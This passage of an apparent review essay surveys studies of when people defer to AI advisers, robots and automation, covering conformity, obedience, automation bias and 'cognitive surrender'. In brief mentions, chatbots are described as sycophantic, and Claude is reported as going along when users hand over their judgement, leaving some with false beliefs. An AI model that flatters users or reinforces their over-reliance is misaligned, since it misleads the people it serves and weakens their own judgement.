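People also use beliefs about competence when the adviser is human. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. Someone who treated a chatbot like a person would therefore still consider how competent it was. Evidence counts against the social-habit account only if it shows that people apply different standards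 to machines and humans.

### Machine and human partners compared

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, looked for such differences in 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each study, people dealt with either a machine or a human partner, and the two performed equally well. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 is medium-sized, and a negative figure means people showed less of the response to the machine.

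| Response to the partner | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|
| Regarding it as able to act intentionally | −0.71 |
| Helping it or sharing with it | −0.65 |
| Holding it responsible for outcomes | −0.51 |
| Regarding it as competent | −0.46 |
| Expressing trust in it | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Relying on it | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Aligning with it, which includes taking its advice | −0.004 (not significant) |

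People thought less of the machine than of a person but relied on it just as much. In their work on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues likewise found that labelling a reply as human or AI made no significant difference to its effect.

The equal reliance supports the social-habit account, because people seem to have behaved the same way despite their lower opinion of the machine. But an automatic habit should also have made them equally generous to machines and humans, and they were much less generous to machines. A simpler explanation for the equal reliance is that the partners performed equally well, so people who just watched the results would have relied on both equally. The studies of reliance also varied more than chance would explain, so an average near zero may hide effects in opposite directions.

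Interacting with a machine seems to weaken people's doubts about it. People who were asked to imagine a machine partner rated it 0.71 standard deviations lower than a human on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs. The difference disappeared in studies where people interacted with a machine in real time. Surveys of general attitudes to AI may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave when they use it.

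High trust does not guarantee deference either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. The AI shared more facts and stated its opinion more often, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Since human advice had no effect either, the experiment doesn't show whether people follow humans and AI equally when advice does affect their decisions.

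### Whether a humanlike manner makes people defer

Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the more conversational version more.

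The social-habit account predicts this result, but Liao and Sundar explain it through beliefs. They found that the conversational style made people less likely to see the assistant as mechanical and unfeeling, and that this accounted for the higher trust. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the style but not the beliefs. People who trusted the assistant for some other reason might then have come to see it as less mechanical.

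In Sidney Scott-Sharoni's experiments, by contrast, people deferred less to AI that seemed more human, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). In one experiment, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less they changed their answers. In a second experiment, an AI with a voice advised participants on moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant charges too little. They liked the humanlike version better but followed the robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni thinks this is because people see machines as more objective than humans, a favourable form of the machine heuristic.

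Her third experiment fits the social-habit account better. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They cooperated less over time with a humanlike agent, but their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that they would retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate, and people don't usually retaliate against something they regard as just a device. In the last experiment, a driving simulation, participants didn't consistently obey either agent. Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes for these experiments, so the results deserve less weight than those of the larger published experiments.

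Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied a chatbot's tone while keeping the information the same. They asked 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil, and showed them the chatbot's answer to each. Three of the six answers were wrong, and participants were free to check elsewhere. Half the participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the other half saw a warm one that added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

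Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people agree with wrong answers, but their figures suggest that it may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. Warmth raised the odds of agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the result for all answers combined. Warmth did not significantly affect how often people checked the answers. That depended mostly on the person, since 82 participants consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did.

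Beliefs about the chatbot seem to have mattered more than its tone. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, and this belief predicted agreement better than whether the answer was right. But people rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard for the chatbot because they had already rejected its answer.

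A humanlike appearance has a less certain effect. In an experiment reported in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026), 536 people in China watched an AI presenter give advice on sleep. A presenter with a more realistic face, more gestures and a more personal style seemed more socially present to them, but had no significant direct effect on their trust in the advice. Viewers who felt this presence more strongly also tended to find the presenter more credible and to trust the advice more. They answered all these questions at the same time, so it is unclear which judgement led to which.

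These experiments don't support a general rule that people defer more to humanlike machines, because Scott-Sharoni's trivia experiment and Yazan and colleagues' experiment had opposite results even though both used factual questions. One possible reason is that a chatbot with a friendly tone is still recognisably a machine, whereas an agent that seems more like a person loses the advantage of seeming objective. Another is that Scott-Sharoni's first result comes from comparing people who saw the AI differently, and those people may have differed in other ways too.

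### When people prefer AI

Studies of whether people want advice from a machine long seemed to contradict one another. An influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's. A 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes both papers as background to a meta-analysis meant to reconcile them.

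The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise.

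These are averages, and individuals varied a great deal. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58 per cent of the time. A difference of 0.50 in favour of humans means that the human's rating would be higher about 64 per cent of the time.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often prefer a human doctor to identify skin cancer even when an AI is more accurate, because they feel the decision requires someone who understands their circumstances. People are happier to use AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist painted a picture.

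This is strong evidence that people hold machines and humans to different standards, as the belief account predicts, but it is less direct evidence of what they are thinking. MIT Sloan explains that coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. The ratings predict the settings in which people favour AI, but they don't show that the participants themselves considered those two factors.

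In a meta-analysis of tourism studies, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that aversion to AI was stronger when the AI was highly humanlike, and that it weakened or even reversed in very embarrassing situations. A guest with an embarrassing request may prefer a machine at the desk because they believe it won't judge them. This is hard to explain by social habit, because a guest who automatically treated the machine as a person would be just as embarrassed.

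Attitudes have also changed over time. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research. On average, people were mildly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Their judgements of AI's performance and competence improved the most. AI improved greatly over this period, so the trend fits the idea that people act on beliefs about what machines can do. It fits less well with the idea of an automatic response that experience can't change. But the types of AI and the tasks that researchers chose also changed, which could explain part of the trend.

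The two large meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. It is therefore hard to say whether a body makes people regard a machine more or less highly as an adviser.

People's preference for human or AI advice also depends on whether they have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice had no significant preference, while those who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the matter had little to do with them personally. People rated health plans from an AI as highly as plans from a human when they didn't have to adopt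 one, but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended.

The social-habit account doesn't explain why having to act should matter, but the belief account offers an explanation. Someone who must live with the result has more reason to want advice that fits their case. They may also want an adviser who can take responsibility, and Zhou and colleagues found that people hold machines less responsible than humans.

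This preference for human advice seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people rely on machines and humans equally. The findings may differ because of what people know about the adviser. Zhou and colleagues included only partners that performed equally well, and people who deal with a partner can often see how it performs. Someone choosing a health plan usually can't see how the adviser has performed and has to rely on general beliefs about machines and people. Zehnle and colleagues also found that differences shrank as experiments became more realistic, so these studies may overstate how reluctant people are to take a machine's advice in everyday life.

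The belief account therefore better explains whether people want a machine's opinion, and on which questions. Social habit may explain more of how they judge the answer once they have asked. Someone may consult a chatbot because they believe it has learned from more tax guides than any accountant could read, then take its long, confident reply as a sign that this particular answer is right, as they would with an accountant. Steyvers and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake even though they knew the answers came from a language model, so reminding users that a chatbot is a machine probably won't prevent it.

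## Whether machines exert the pressure of a group or a superior

Someone who takes a chatbot's long, confident reply as a sign of knowledge is trying to find the right answer. But people also go along with a group to avoid standing out, and obey a superior because refusing is hard. If these social habits carry over to machines, people might feel similar pressure from several chatbots that agree, or from one machine that gives orders.

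### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the best-known test of group pressure, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated seven to nine male students together and asked them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were working for him. On 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat near the end, answered after hearing most of them. People matching the lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 subjects accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, although about a quarter never did.

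Asch made the task easy because people who follow a group on a hard question may think the group knows better. His subjects could see the right answer, so their yielding looks more like normative influence, the wish to avoid disapproval.

The separation isn't complete, because some subjects told Asch afterwards that they had quickly decided they were wrong and the others right. This was reasonable, since half a dozen honest people with good eyesight rarely make the same mistake. Others suspected that the group was just following the first speaker, but yielded anyway. A cleaner test compares what people say in front of the group with what they write privately. People who believe the group will give its answer both times, while those who only fear its disapproval will give it aloud but write something else.

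Asch also varied the group's size and unanimity. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but larger majorities added little. Subjects with a single ally who answered correctly erred only a quarter as often as those facing a unanimous majority. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority cut the error rate to 9 per cent. Such a dissenter didn't help the subject find the right line, so much of the group's influence seems to have come from the subject being alone in disagreeing.

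### Robots in place of the students

Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, repeated the experiment with four small humanoid robots and added a task about the past tense of verbs. People conformed to human actors but not significantly to the robots. Another team had its robots look at one another in synchrony before answering, and also found no significant conformity.

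Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the right answers had been too obvious. They had 30 adults play a game with three snowman-shaped robots, each 15 centimetres tall. In each round, participants chose which of six whimsical drawings best matched a word, such as "irony", and could then change their choice. Half of them saw the robots' first choices before making their final one. In the six rounds where all three robots picked the same card and the participant picked another, those who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card 29 per cent of the time. Those who couldn't see them switched to that card 6 per cent of the time.

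At first, participants who saw the robots' choices conformed about as often as Asch's subjects, but many stopped after the robots had been wrong. This suggests they were using the robots as a source of information, because fear of standing out would be less likely to fade when the robots lost a round. But the final choices appeared on a shared screen with names attached, so the experiment doesn't rule out some social pressure.

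Children may be more susceptible than adults to pressure from robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer et al., 2018) used Asch's visual task and found that adults gave in to other people but resisted robots. Children adopted a false claim when a group of robots made it, according to Bielefeld University (2018). Vollmer, quoted by Bower, says children may see a robot as a social character rather than a machine.

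Adults in these experiments followed robots when the answer was uncertain but not when it was obvious. The robots were toys and small humanoids with no information that an adult lacked, so the results are weak evidence of how people respond to advisers they have good reason to think are well informed.

### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested such advisers with 348 participants. Some participants had a single AI, as described earlier, while others had three or five AI advisers for the same predictions about income, reoffending and dating. These advisers were each as accurate as the single AI but often disagreed with one another.

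With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64 to 68 per cent. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not improve significantly, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The number of advisers made no significant difference to how often people switched to the majority's answer, but whether the advisers agreed did make a difference. The table shows how often participants switched when they had first disagreed with the AI, or with most of the panel.

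| Advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A dissenting AI on the panel made participants more independent but not much better at telling good advice from bad. When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it 79 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when one adviser dissented. When the majority was right and the participant had started with the wrong answer, the participant switched 90 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous and only 46 per cent if it was split.

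Agreement among advisers is evidence, so following a unanimous panel more readily is not in itself a sign of pressure. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their unanimous answer is right about 93 per cent of the time. The agreement of the advisers in the study was probably weaker evidence, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases. On the same assumptions of accuracy and independence, a 2-to-1 or 3-to-2 majority is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as a single adviser. Yet participants followed 2-to-1 majorities less often than they followed a single adviser, and 3-to-2 majorities less often still.

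A dissenter therefore seems to weaken a majority's influence more than the dissent warrants as evidence, much as in Asch's experiment. But the cause may be less social, because the cases that split a panel were probably harder, and participants may have noticed this or found the dissenter's explanation convincing. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits simply confused people, whose confidence fell after they saw such splits.

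Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that their participants showed a mixture of vote-counting and conformity. Some comments support this. One participant described "majority voting", and another "felt I had to go along" when the AIs formed a majority. But participants seem to have felt little pressure. When they rated whether the AI was pushy or put pressure on them, the averages were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and they didn't clearly increase as the number of advisers rose from one to five. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, and that result could easily be due to chance.

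Making the advisers seem human had little effect on how often participants switched their answers. A further 88 participants saw panels of three advisers with photographs of faces, names and a conversational style. They switched in 63, 41 and 52 per cent of disagreements on the three tasks, compared with 64, 40 and 45 per cent for the plain panels, and none of the differences was significant. On the income task, those who felt more pressure from the humanlike advisers followed them more, and one participant complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy". A humanlike panel may influence a few people without changing the average. All the participants were Japanese-speaking crowd workers doing short tasks with little at stake, and conformity varies between cultures.

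An AI may have more social influence when it takes the role of a fellow listener. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them to improve their habits. For three-quarters of the participants, a second AI called Yuu joined them in listening and was sceptical at first. Yuu either accepted the advice in the third turn or never did. Participants' acceptance rose sharply when Yuu accepted the advice. When Yuu never accepted it, their attitudes changed less than those of people who had no companion.

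Some participants had first chatted with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Among those who saw Yuu persuaded, the chat increased the change in attitude by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. A chat about cleaning provides no evidence about nutrition, so this looks more like an effect of fellowship than of information. But with or without the chat, people whose companion was persuaded did not change significantly more than people with no companion. The sceptic had the clearest effect, and may have made it easier to say no, as Asch's dissenters did. The researchers measured what people said they would like to eat, not what they ate.

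### Reasons or pressure

Unlike these experiments, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared public answers with private ones. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas similar to the "trolley problem", such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. A second group answered on a video call after hearing most of six actors, who all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI, though a hidden assistant was playing recordings. For one group the voice gave only an answer, and for the other it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave an answer that went against what most people think is right.

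| Source of the answers | Average distance from the expected conforming answers (lower means more conformity) |
|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 |

The AI that gave reasons moved people significantly more than the one that didn't, by a large margin of 0.8 standard deviations. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of the human majority, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

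Participants also wrote each answer on a private form. Spoken answers differed from written ones 56 per cent of the time in the human group, 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with the AI that did not. People often agreed with the group aloud while privately disagreeing, but they rarely did this with the AI. One participant said, "What is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Others in the human group described anxiety and fear of judgement.

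So the human majority's influence came largely from pressure, and the AI's did not. The AI's reasons may have persuaded people, in which case nobody deferred, but they may also have made the AI seem more competent, so that people trusted its verdict without weighing the argument. The interviews contain evidence of both. One participant said the AI had made a position clearer, while another supposed that all the moral norms had been uploaded into it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise confidence even when they don't help people judge the answer, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. To settle the question, researchers would need one group that read the reasons without being told their source, and another in which the human majority gave reasons too.

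Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasons may change attitudes more lastingly than a group does. The matching written answers are consistent with this, but nobody questioned the participants again later. The study also covered only one country and one set of dilemmas, and it used a scripted voice that couldn't reply to participants. Its account of the measure is confusing because it takes the expected answers from the control group, although the actors and the AI were supposed to contradict that group. The gap between spoken and written answers is easier to interpret than the averages.

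### Orders from a machine

A superior, unlike a group, gives orders. In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every mistake, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, but the men didn't know that. At 300 volts the learner banged on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. Whenever a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 65 per cent went to the maximum of 450.

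Milgram's design set an order against the participant's own conscience, so obedience is hard to explain as a search for the right answer. His later variations showed that obedience depended heavily on the setting. When two fellow "teachers" refused to continue, only 4 of 40 men obeyed to the end. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth did, and a chatbot's situation is closer to this than to that of an experimenter in the room.

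Researchers at the University of Manitoba, among them Denise Geiskkovitch, have studied obedience to robots by giving people a boring task instead of asking them to deliver shocks. In their first experiment, published in 2013, 27 people had to rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. Either a man or a small humanoid robot ran the session and urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue. With the man in charge, 86 per cent stayed to the end, compared with 46 per cent with the robot. The groups were too small to measure the gap precisely, but nearly half of the robot's group still kept at a pointless task because it told them to.

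Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech simulated an emergency in 2016. A robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, and half of them saw it lose its way. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. This is strong evidence of misplaced reliance but weaker evidence of obedience, since people in smoke may well think a guide robot has information they lack.

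In both experiments, some of the robot's authority also came from the researchers who had put it there. A participant who refused to rename another file would disappoint them, whoever gave the instruction. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, lists five sources of authority in organisations: formal position, expertise, personal relationships, coercion and control over rewards. He argues that machines have mainly expertise. A cashier once told Hawkins's mother that a paperback cost over a thousand dollars, and pointed to the screen when she objected. The cashier may not have believed the price. Shops employ cashiers to report what the scanner shows, so he was probably deferring to his employer.

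Whether people obey a machine therefore depends partly on who deploys it. A program that sets a driver's shifts can have all five kinds of power if the company gives it them. A chatbot that someone consults at home has expertise, or appears to, and perhaps something like a personal relationship with the user, but it can't punish anyone for ignoring it.

### Users who put a chatbot in charge

Some users nevertheless treat a chatbot as a superior. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations so that researchers did not have to read private exchanges. One pattern was "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI's guidance as superior or definitive. It ranges from mild cases, in which the user tells Claude that it is the expert on some subject,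 to severe ones, in which the user submits to it completely.

Anthropic reported that mild cases made up about 1 in 175 conversations and severe ones about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases daily. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined more closely, users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor. A fair number called it "Master" or described themselves as its property, and a few treated it as a god, a parent or a husband. Some asked its permission for everyday decisions, or let it direct their relationships and finances.

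These counts are rough. The severe cases include role-play and comments in code such as "Problem solved, my master". In some flagged conversations, users instead demanded that Claude call *them* master. Such false alarms may explain why severe cases were more common than moderate ones, at 1 in 8,500. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed someone who asks one ordinary question before every decision.

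Sharma and colleagues also rated conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They found moderate or severe potential for at least one of these in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software. It was more common where users treated Claude as an authority. They don't count deference as harmful in itself, since patients rightly defer to doctors.

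Very little of this looks like pressure from the machine. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily handed over their judgement and Claude went along with it. This is nearly the reverse of Milgram's experiments, in which the experimenter pressed wavering subjects to continue. A chatbot could therefore end up directing parts of someone's life without ever giving an unrequested order.

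Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for these harms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have started to rely on Claude more, or different users may have started to leave ratings, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written. A typical regret was "I should have listened to my own intuition." But users who had apparently taken on false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything was wrong.

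## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong, and what helps them

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether people in cockpits and hospitals notice errors by the machines they supervise, which are right nearly all the time.

### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two ways people fail to supervise automated systems. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely than it requires, and automation bias is accepting its output without seeking or heeding other evidence. These failures can lead to errors of omission, as when a pilot misses a falling fuel reading because no alarm has sounded, or errors of commission, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that a program recommends despite an allergy listed in the patient's notes.

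According to the review, people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. Automation bias also affects both groups, in teams as well as individually, and the review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Expertise may change which mistakes people make. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues (2021) on doctors who read scans with an AI's help. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice misled novices more often.

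Divided attention explains well why someone misses a gauge, but less well why someone who asks a chatbot a single question, with nothing else to do, accepts a wrong answer. People may also defer to save effort.

### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists sometimes call people cognitive misers because they avoid hard thinking when they can reach an answer more easily. A popular family of theories distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the person's brain. They distinguish offloading, where people use the AI's help within their own reasoning, from surrender, where they adopt its answer with minimal scrutiny. They think people surrender not only to save effort but also because a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative, so the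 doubts that would normally prompt them to stop and think never arise.

They tested this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in all. Preregistered means that they recorded their predictions and methods in advance. Each participant answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5.

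In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the AI give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases. Using the chat was optional, and those with access opened it for a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

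People without AI got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct, 25 points higher, and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty, about 14 points lower (the paper's abstract gives 15).

The follow rate for wrong advice overstates how much people deferred, because many participants would have given the same tempting answer without help. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, although it includes people who never opened the chat. If those who opened it would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI, a faulty answer cut their accuracy from 46 per cent to about 19.

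Access to AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of this increase was justified, because people with access to AI got about 51 per cent right overall, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more faulty answers. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every question, they were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that people usually didn't notice its errors.

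### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Time pressure did not make people consult the AI more often in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, as it should have if people defer to save effort. About half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question they had to answer without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. They opened the chat for 50 per cent of the other questions, compared with 54 per cent without a limit, perhaps because typing a question also takes time.

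The time limit didn't reliably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong either. Among those who used the AI at least twice, accuracy fell from 80 to 71 per cent when the AI was right, and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. In an analysis of all three experiments, hurried people were more likely to adopt a wrong answer than to correct it. But Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong when people ran out of time, so some of the lower accuracy reflects slowness rather than deference.

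The third experiment had 450 participants, recruited online. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers the AI gave them, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. The table shows their accuracy.

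| | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Payment and feedback clearly helped, but a wrong AI still made people much less accurate than they were alone. The gap was 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them. Payment and feedback may simply have made people think harder about every question, whether or not they consulted the AI. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the figures without AI come from only one question per person. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

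People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did better on a short intelligence test, were more likely to correct those answers. This fits the effort-saving account, but Shaw and Nave measured these traits without changing them, so the traits may not be what caused people to follow or correct the AI.

### Giving up "I don't know"

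Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they chose to withhold an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details, so a language model has little text to learn them from. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

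Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgement on 36 per cent of questions, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank. Those who could consult the AI did so on 6 per cent. The live AI had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers from the same model. This time people suspended judgement on 44 per cent of questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

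The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers often do above search results.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
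|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat, reminders of the money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic AI answer, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic AI answer, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The experiment in the top two rows also measured confidence. With no money at stake, access to AI raised confidence from about 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Because accuracy fell, some people must have abandoned correct answers they would have given without the AI, rather than only using its guesses to fill gaps in their knowledge.

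Declining to answer would often have been better. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI got 16 per cent of questions right and 76 per cent wrong when money was at stake. With 10 cents gained or lost per answer, that is an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI got 27 per cent right and 32 per cent wrong, and lost about 3 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that putting money at stake would make people say "I don't know" more often, but less so when AI was available. None of the three experiments showed that AI weakened the effect. In the experiment with reminders, for example, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that money and AI affect people's willingness to answer largely independently.

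That conclusion depends on counting in percentage points. In relative terms, money had a stronger effect on people with AI. The share of them who declined quadrupled, from 2 to 8 per cent, while the share among people without AI rose by about a quarter, from 32 to 41 per cent. People with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

### Whether following the AI was a mistake

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people can know when they delegate. The participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and nobody told them which model they were using. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the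 hardest one but were often right on the others. A participant who expected an AI of that quality had good reason to believe its answers.

People who have just looked something up also normally stop saying "I don't know". If the researchers had handed out a film guide full of misprints, the share of "I don't know" answers would probably have fallen too. To find out whether AI has a special effect, they would need to compare it with an equally reputable source. They would also need to test an AI that is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge nobody has yet done.

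The results suggest that some people followed the AI without much thought. When money was at stake, participants asked for its advice less often and gave more right answers, although the advice was no better or worse. At least some of them seem to have ignored their doubts, or their memories of the film, when a mistake cost nothing.

The objection has less force against Shaw and Nave, because their participants could check many of the answers by reasoning, which is impossible with a question about the colour of a film costume. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs a dollar more, the two cost $1.20 together, which is not the total given in the puzzle, so the answer must be wrong.

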